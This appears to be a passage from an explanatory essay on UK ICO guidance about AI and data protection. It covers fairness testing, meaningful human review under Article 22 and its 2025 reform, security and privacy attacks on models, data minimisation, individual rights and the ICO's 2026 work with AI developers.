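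The academic reviewers complained that the ICO listed these measures and said they conflict, but did not rank them. They suggested pointing to rules in particular sectors, such as the four-fifths rule in US recruitment. This rule of thumb treats a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it is below 80% of the most successful group's rate. If the bank lends to everyone without a flag, it accepts 50% of group A and 75% of group B. Group A's rate is then only 67% of group B's, so the model would fail. But the rule compares only outcomes, so adopting it for lending would mean choosing outcome parity over calibration. A general ranking therefore seems unwise, though the ICO could have shown how an organisation might choose between the tests in one real case.

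### The Equality Act objection

The ICO's 2019 blog post *Human bias and discrimination in AI systems* had described the GDPR as complementing the Equality Act 2010, the main anti-discrimination law in Great Britain. Respondents to the consultation objected that the draft did not separate the two laws clearly enough. An organisation could do everything the ICO asked under the fairness principle and still breach the Equality Act. Respondents also pointed out that not every disparity is discrimination, and that not all discrimination is unlawful.

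For example, the higher rate of wrong flags in group A might be indirect discrimination, which can be lawful if the bank shows that its model is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. None of the three tests can determine whether the model is proportionate. Some technical remedies could also create a new legal problem. The ICO had suggested in the draft that an organisation might train separate models for men and women, but it warned that this could break the law, as with different car insurance premiums for each sex.

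The ICO agreed with the objection and said it had clarified in the final guidance that the fairness techniques "may not be suitable to comply with equalities law", and that the guidance covered only data protection. Tannock's review for SCL quotes the final text on data protection and equality duties: "Compliance with one will not guarantee compliance with the other." This was correct, but it meant a bank could not use the guidance to find out whether its model was lawful overall.

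### Testing with sensitive data

To compare groups, the bank has to know who belongs to each. Sex and age are protected characteristics under the Equality Act but are not special category data, so the bank can test for bias by sex without an Article 9 condition. Testing by race, religion or sexual orientation requires one.

The ICO gave the example of an employer that wants to know whether its CV-scoring system discriminates by religion. The employer collects data on the religious beliefs of a sample of applicants and compares their results. It can rely on a condition in the Data Protection Act for monitoring equality of opportunity. A university researcher who adds racial labels to photographs to test facial recognition systems can rely on the condition for research. If an organisation collected the data for another purpose, it must check that testing is compatible with that purpose, and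 it needs fresh consent if it originally relied on consent.

Using sensitive data to make the decisions themselves is much harder to justify. The ICO noted that a model for sorting job applicants might treat disabled people more fairly if it used data about their disabilities, because it could then account for their effect on other facts, such as a gap in employment. But the equality monitoring condition does not cover decisions about particular people, so the employer would need explicit consent or a different public interest condition. An organisation may therefore be able to measure a bias lawfully but not to correct it in the most direct way.

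The ICO also wanted organisations to set limits in advance on how far results could vary between groups, and to stop using a system that exceeded them. It suggested running a new system alongside the old one for a while and investigating any large differences in how the two systems treated protected groups.

### Article 22 and its safeguards

In 2020, Article 22 of the GDPR limited when organisations could make solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as a bank's refusal of a loan, and required safeguards when they did. The bank had to tell applicants about the processing and let them ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. It also had to check regularly that the system was working as intended.

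The ICO expected many challenges to succeed. An applicant might be unlike anyone in the training data, or the challenge might expose a poor design choice, such as grouping everyone aged 20 to 39 together. In the draft, the ICO told organisations to make it easy for people to contact someone who could intervene, for example through a link on the page that gives the decision. Organisations should also record each challenge and its result, and change the system if staff kept having to overturn its decisions. If mistakes were serious or frequent, they might have to suspend it.

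These safeguards did not apply if a person was meaningfully involved in the decision. In its consultation response, the ICO also confirmed that people had a right to meaningful information about the logic involved only when a decision was solely automated and had significant effects. A bank could therefore avoid a lot of work by involving a loan officer in each decision, so it was important to define what the officer had to do for that involvement to count as meaningful.

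### What makes human review meaningful

The ICO said in the draft that a human "rubber-stamping" a decision does not take it outside Article 22. Human reviewers had to check the system's recommendation, have the authority and competence to go against it, and weigh it alongside all the input data and other factors. The academic reviewers welcomed this discussion and thought the existing literature had not explored the problem well.

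The ICO added that a review is "arguably" not meaningful if reviewers can see only the data the model used. This seems too strict as a general rule, since a loan officer who reads the same file carefully and disagrees with the model has used judgement. But the ICO's suggestion that reviewers might speak to the person concerned is good advice for spotting outliers, whose unusual circumstances may not be in the file.

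Two problems can reduce human review to a formality. **Automation bias** is the tendency to rely on a computer's output and stop questioning it. The ICO thought people trust AI models partly because mathematics seems objective. **Lack of interpretability** means the reviewer cannot understand why the model produced its output, and so has little basis for disagreeing.

The ICO thought that solving automation bias would take more than training. It wanted organisations to plan for human review from the design stage, decide which factors to leave to the reviewers, and test the interface with them. To assess interpretability, it suggested asking whether a reviewer can predict how the output would change with different inputs, identify the most important inputs, and tell when the output might be wrong.

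Reviewers could use LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a method that explains a single output. It runs the complex model on cases similar to the applicant's and fits a simpler model to the results. The loan officer might learn that, for people like this applicant, existing debt matters most. The ICO warned that such explanations do not represent the system's actual logic and can mislead. It also suggested showing a confidence score with each output so that reviewers could spend more time on the uncertain ones.

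Training should teach reviewers how the system works, when and why it may be wrong, and what their expertise is meant to add. They should be able to explain why they accepted or rejected an output, and be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding it. The ICO said this confidence also depends on the organisation's culture.

Organisations then had to monitor how often reviewers disagreed with the system and why. A good reviewer of a good model will agree with it most of the time, so a high rate of agreement does not prove that reviewers are careless. The ICO was concerned about reviewers who both routinely agreed and could not show that they had really assessed the outputs. It suggested "mystery shopping", in which the organisation feeds in misleading data that should make the reviewer disagree with the AI. An organisation should also work out how long a proper review takes, since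 staff with too many cases have little choice but to agree.

Human review has drawbacks, because reviewers may need to see more personal data and may bring back the human prejudices that the organisation had hoped to remove.

### The reform of 2025 and 2026

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. The lawyer Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new provisions took effect on 5 February 2026 and are not retroactive. In its draft guidance of March 2026, the ICO described the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy.

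Organisations no longer have to fit every significant automated decision into one of the old exceptions. The draft guidance chapter *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (ICO, 2026) sets out two remaining restrictions on this kind of automated decision-making (ADM). An organisation that uses special category data for such a decision needs either explicit consent, or both a substantial public interest condition and a contract or legal authority. Organisations also cannot base these decisions on "recognised legitimate interests", a new lawful basis for a list of approved public interest purposes. Ordinary legitimate interests remain available, so the bank could refuse loans automatically on that basis if it used no special category data and kept the safeguards.

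The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". The ICO's new criteria resemble those of 2020 in requiring the reviewer to have training, discretion and the authority to change the result. However, they do not include considering factors beyond those the decision was based on. The ICO is firmer about timing and coverage. The review must come before the organisation applies the decision, and spot checks are not enough because they leave some people's decisions unchecked. Designing the system does not count as involvement either. The law firm Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment* said that the final guidance was expected later in 2026, ahead of the statutory code.

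On the same day as the draft guidance, the ICO published *Recruitment rewired*, a report based on evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. It found that many employers using automated recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions. According to Inside Privacy, many of them had described their tools as decision support. The employers took part voluntarily and the ICO did not audit them, so the report cannot show how common the problem is across the country. It might also understate the problem, because employers with something to hide had little reason to volunteer.

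The ICO's chapter *Meaningful human involvement* describes a hiring manager who receives each candidate's answers and a red, amber or green score. The manager is trained to review all the scores, but concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts these rejections as solely automated, even though the manager made the final click and had all the information needed for a proper review.

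The successful candidates in this example get the most careful review, though they need it least. The same could easily happen at the bank if loan officers read the unflagged files closely but accepted the model's flags without checking them. In the invented bank example, the model wrongly flagged 375 reliable payers across the two groups, and none of them would get a real review.

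## Personal data in training sets and models: security, minimisation and individual rights

Careful human review can protect a loan applicant from a bad decision, but it can't protect her data from a leak. To build a credit model, a bank has to copy thousands of old loan records out of the systems that normally protect them, and the finished model may reveal information about the borrowers.

The ICO dealt with these risks in part three of the guidance. The text survives in a later edition, and its figures, examples and advice are probably unchanged from July 2020.

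### Copied data and borrowed code

Data protection law requires security that fits the risk, so there is no standard list of measures. AI makes some familiar risks worse. A data scientist might export a bank's loan records, compress them for a colleague and upload them to a cloud service, leaving a copy at each step. The ICO wanted technical teams to record every movement and storage location of personal data, and to delete intermediate files once nobody needed them. Depending on the risk, the bank might also have to remove identifying details before the data left its source. The ICO also said that people who come to AI from research, or from work with non-personal data, may not be used to making security a priority.

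Few organisations write all their own AI software. The ICO cited a study which found that the most popular machine learning frameworks contained up to 887,000 lines of code and relied on 137 external dependencies (other software that a framework needs to run). Long code is not necessarily unsafe, but a bank is unlikely to read all of it before training a credit model.

In the ICO's example, a recruiter hires an engineer to build a CV filter. The engineer downloads several open-source libraries, one of which converts raw training data into the right format. An unsafe default setting in that library lets an attacker disguise malicious code as training data and run it on the recruiter's system. A similar flaw was discovered in January 2019 in NumPy, a library that many machine learning developers use.

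The ICO's remedies were mostly ordinary good practice, such as subscribing to security warnings and reviewing code. The ICO also suggested separating model development from the rest of the organisation's IT, for instance by using a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs in isolation on a real one.

Several respondents complained that the security advice was not specific enough to AI. The ICO removed some of the more general parts but thought the rest applied well enough to AI, even if it also applied to other software. This seems fair, because a flaw in a bank's data-loading code is just as dangerous when it has nothing to do with machine learning. At respondents' suggestion, the ICO also added advice to consider the whole chain of software around a model.

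### How a model can reveal its training data

The ICO described two kinds of attack that can sometimes reveal information about the people in a model's training data from the model's predictions alone.

In a **model inversion** attack, the attacker already knows something about a person in the training data and infers more by observing the model's inputs and outputs. An early study used a model that predicted the right dose of an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents blood clots, from patient data including genetic markers. An attacker who knew some demographic facts about the patients could infer their genetic markers without access to the training data. The ICO stressed that such an attack goes beyond generic inferences. Learning from a model that a marker is common among older patients, for example, does not reveal any individual's record.

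In another study, researchers attacked a face recognition system that responded to a photograph with a name and a confidence score. They submitted many randomly generated faces and used the resulting names and scores to reconstruct the faces of people in the training data. The images were imperfect, but human reviewers matched them to the right people with 95% accuracy. Matching a rough image to someone in a known set is easier than identifying a stranger from it. Both studies date from the mid-2010s and used models that were tiny by current standards.

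**Membership inference** reveals only whether someone was in the training data. Suppose a hospital group trains a model on patient records to predict when patients will go home. The model will tend to be unusually confident about patients whose records were in the training data, so an attacker who already has some information about a patient could work out that they visited one of the hospitals during a certain period. Learning that someone was in a large sample of the general population does little harm, but learning that they were in a dataset of HIV patients reveals their diagnosis.

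The attacker's access to the model also matters. With **black-box** access, an attacker can only query the model and see the results, which was enough for the attacks above. With **white-box** access, the attacker can inspect the model's code and parameters, but not its training data.

Some models store training examples by design, so personal data can be obtained from them without an attack. A k-nearest neighbours model, for example, scores a new applicant by finding the most similar past borrowers, so it has to keep their records. A support vector machine keeps the examples that determine the boundary between good and bad risks. If a bank sells either kind of model, it also hands over some of its borrowers' data, and the ICO said it should treat the sale as a transfer of personal data.

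Large language models can leak personal data more directly, because they sometimes repeat passages from their training data word for word, and these can include personal details. *Artificial intelligence*, a briefing by the law firm Osborne Clarke, reports that the ICO and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together EU data protection regulators, both think trained models may themselves contain personal data. The ICO had already taken this view of simpler models in its guidance.

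### Safeguards and their limits

One likely cause of these leaks is overfitting, in which a model learns details of particular training examples in addition to the general pattern. At respondents' suggestion, the ICO explained that this can happen when a model uses too many facts about each person, has too few examples, or both. Avoiding overfitting improves both performance and privacy, but models that are not overfitted can still leak.

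The bank could also hide from outsiders the confidence scores that both kinds of attack can exploit. It could still show them to its loan officers, since the ICO also suggested giving these scores to human reviewers. Some methods of explaining a model's outputs can also make attacks easier, although the ICO said researchers were still debating how serious this risk was.

If other firms query the model over the internet, the bank can watch for suspicious patterns, limit the number of queries and block accounts. It loses most of these options if it gives them the whole model. Similarly, Almond and Hayter (2025), writing for the ICO and the competition regulator in *Harnessing Innovation and Growth Opportunities from AI Foundation Models*, note that developers who release a large model openly lose control over how others use it, while those who keep it closed can rely more on technical controls.

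In its draft guidance, the ICO made developers responsible for ensuring that their clients' use of a model did not expose personal data. Some respondents called this unreasonable because it is sometimes difficult to guarantee that nothing will leak. The ICO agreed and instead made developers responsible for "assessing and mitigating" the risk. This change was sensible, because nobody can promise that a model will withstand attacks that do not exist yet, but it means that personal data could leak even if the developer has done everything the ICO asked.

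The ICO treated **adversarial examples** separately. These are inputs deliberately altered so that a model misclassifies them, such as a stop sign with stickers on it that a person would still recognise. They may raise no data protection issue if they involve no personal data. However, a slight distortion of one person's photograph can make a face recognition system identify them as someone else, which could be serious if the police or a bank relies on the result. The ICO also noted that an attack on a cloud AI service might fall under the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 even if no personal data is involved. The ICO enforces those regulations for cloud providers, search engines and online marketplaces.

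### Why minimisation allows large datasets

An organisation that holds less personal data has less to leak. The GDPR requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. This limit depends on the purpose and is not a maximum number of records, so it can be reconciled with machine learning, where more data usually makes models more accurate. The bank can use 100,000 loan records if it needs that many to predict defaults accurately enough, but if 20,000 would do, it should not use the rest.

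The data minimisation principle also requires personal data to be "adequate". Respondents raised the case of an organisation that collects more data on a minority group so that its model works better for them. The principle allows this if the organisation can show that it needs the extra data to treat the group fairly.

The ICO thought that data scientists might, by default, collect as much data as possible without asking whether less would do. It wanted organisations to consider minimisation from the design stage, or before signing a contract if they were buying a system. The simplest technique is feature selection, which means using only the facts about each person that help the prediction. An organisation cannot collect data on the off-chance that it will be useful, even if the data later turns out to improve predictions. But it may not know whether a fact helps until it has tried it,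 so it would need a good reason to expect that the fact will help, and could test it on a small sample first.

### Noise, synthetic data and federated learning

Another option is to add random errors, or noise, to each person's data. The ICO's example was predictive text on a phone, which could mix false words with the ones a user typed. No single word would then be reliable evidence about the user, but patterns would still show up across many users.

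Suppose the bank wants to know how many of 1,000 customers have ever missed a rent payment. Each customer's phone tosses a virtual coin. On heads it sends the true answer, and on tails it sends "yes" or "no" at random. If a share *p* of the customers have missed a payment, the share of "yes" answers will be about 0.5*p* + 0.25. So if 400 of the 1,000 answers are "yes", the bank can estimate that *p* is 30%. A "yes" from a particular customer raises the chance that they missed a payment only from 30% to about 56%. The estimate for the whole group will typically be off by about 3 percentage points, but with only 10 customers the typical error would be about 27 points.

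Differential privacy measures this kind of protection. A method is differentially private for a chosen number ε if changing one person's data never makes any result more than e^ε times as likely. In the coin example, someone who has missed a payment sends "yes" 75% of the time, and someone who hasn't missed one sends it 25% of the time. The ratio is 3, so ε is about 1.1. A smaller ε means more privacy and more noise.

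Respondents objected that differential privacy was not mature enough for real use. The ICO kept the discussion but warned that the method might not be suitable or mature enough for a particular organisation. Training a model is harder to protect than a one-question survey because it may use each record many times, and each use can reveal a little more.

In July 2020 the ICO also added **synthetic data**, artificial data about people who do not exist. If nobody can link it to a real person, data protection law does not apply. But making the artificial records realistic requires real ones, and the artificial records might reveal details of these. If the real data includes one person who is unusually tall, rich and old, and the synthetic data includes someone similar, an attacker might guess that the real person's record was in the original data. Changing the data enough to prevent this could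 make it useless for training.

In **federated learning**, several organisations train a shared model without showing each other their data. Each bank in a group, for example, could train a model on its own customers' data and share only the resulting adjustments, called gradients, which the banks combine into one model. This is safer than sharing the records, but gradients can still reveal some personal information, especially in a complex model. The banks may also be joint controllers, even though they can't see each other's data.

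Keeping old training data is a risk. An organisation may need it to retrain a model or find faults, but the ICO said that this need may end once the model is established and unlikely to change. If a model uses only the last 12 months of data, the organisation's retention policy should require deleting anything older.

### Less data at the point of use

An organisation can also reduce the data it handles at inference. A news app could send every story to the user's phone and let a model there choose which to show, so that data about their reading habits never leaves the device. The model has to be small enough to run on a phone, and the organisation that designed and distributed it is still a controller. If the model cannot run on the device, some techniques can hide part of a query from whoever runs it. In the later edition, the ICO describes these as ways to "get an answer without having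 to fully reveal the question".

A phone could also convert a photograph of a face into a "faceprint", a set of numbers describing the face's geometry, and send only that. The ICO said that a faceprint used to identify someone uniquely is special category data, rejecting some respondents' argument that faceprints are not personal data because only one particular model can identify anyone from them. A faceprint from one system may indeed be unusable in another. But if an office door system unlocks by matching an employee's faceprint, it has identified the employee, even though other systems could not.

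The same reasoning applies to records without names. If the bank replaces names with code numbers but can still trace the codes back to people, the data is pseudonymous and data protection law still applies. Only truly anonymous data is exempt.

### Rights over training data and outputs

The ICO said that an organisation planning to train a model on people's data must tell them so when it collects the data. Respondents asked what happens if the organisation decides to train a model only later. It must then tell people about the new purpose and check that this purpose is compatible with the original one. A bank, for example, could not start training a model on ten years of loan records just because it already had them.

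A former borrower can also ask for a copy of her data and have mistakes corrected. These rights cover the training set, but the bank may struggle to find her record if it has removed the names. If it can show that it cannot identify her, Article 11 of the GDPR suspends these rights unless she provides details that pick out her record, such as the date and amount of her loan. The ICO's *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models*, published in December 2024, warned organisations not to use Article 11 to avoid their obligations.

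One wrong income figure among thousands of training records will barely change a lending model, but the same mistake in a new application could lead the lender to refuse the loan. People have a right to correction in both cases, though the second is much more urgent. Applicants can also ask to see their scores.

Respondents said it might be impossible to fulfil such requests when an outside company runs the system and does not provide the necessary information or functions. The ICO replied that organisations must choose a service that enables these rights, and that a contract with a processor must require it to help. This is reasonable for a bank, which can take its business elsewhere, but a firm with five employees may have to accept a large supplier's standard terms. Kazim and his co-authors worried about the burden of the guidance on small firms, and their worry seems especially justified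 here.

### When erasure might require retraining

The right to erasure applies, for example, when the bank no longer needs the data, but not to records the law requires the bank to keep.

If the borrower does have this right, deleting her record from the training set will usually leave the model unchanged. A simple regression might consist of 20 numbers fitted to thousands of borrowers, and nobody could recover her record from them. But if the model stores training examples, it may still contain her record. The bank could delete her record from a k-nearest neighbours model without retraining it. With a support vector machine, her record might affect where the boundary lies, so the bank would probably have to retrain the model without her. The same could apply to a model that does not store records by design, if someone could realistically extract her data from it.

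Some respondents disagreed with the draft's suggestion that retraining and redeploying a model should not be prohibitively expensive. The ICO accepted that it could be in some cases, but said the cost would be lower for organisations with a well-organised system for managing and deploying their models. It added that "this" might not be a legal requirement, but did not make clear whether "this" meant the well-organised system or the retraining.

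If the ICO meant the system, a bank with messy records might still have to retrain its model, however expensive that was. If it meant the retraining, the bank might sometimes only have to delete the data from the training set. The first reading fits the GDPR better, because the right to erasure has no general exception for cost. The bank could collect erasure requests and retrain a small credit model once a month, but that would be unreasonable for a large language model, which can cost many millions of pounds to train.

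### The October 2026 commitments

In 2025, the ICO set up a programme to supervise developers of foundation models, the large models that others adapt for many tasks. It chose 11 companies based on their risk of breaking the rules, their share of the UK market and their use of higher-risk training data.

On 8 October 2026, the regulator named ten AI developers that had made or promised changes: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, reported that the changes include clearer information about how the companies use people's data, better ways for people to exercise their rights, and tougher checks on safeguards. The regulator is monitoring whether the companies deliver. It paused its review of the eleventh company, Elon Musk's xAI, after opening a formal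 investigation into its chatbot, Grok. That investigation was still under way in October.

The regulator also published its expectations for developers of generative models. In *Mind the gap*, the data protection lawyer Jameson lists five topics: transparency, lawful basis, people's rights, whether models contain personal data, and special category data. He points out that no Article 9 condition fits model development neatly, even though broad data collection is likely to pick up sensitive information.

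According to Stan, the ICO said that current training practices still make it hard for developers to comply with data protection law, and that it was raising these problems with the government. In *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*, Heaton (2026) reports that the ICO accepted that one open problem is how someone can get their details removed from a model already trained on them. A developer can delete a web page from its training set and stop a chatbot from repeating the page's details about someone, but neither step removes what the model has already learned from the page.
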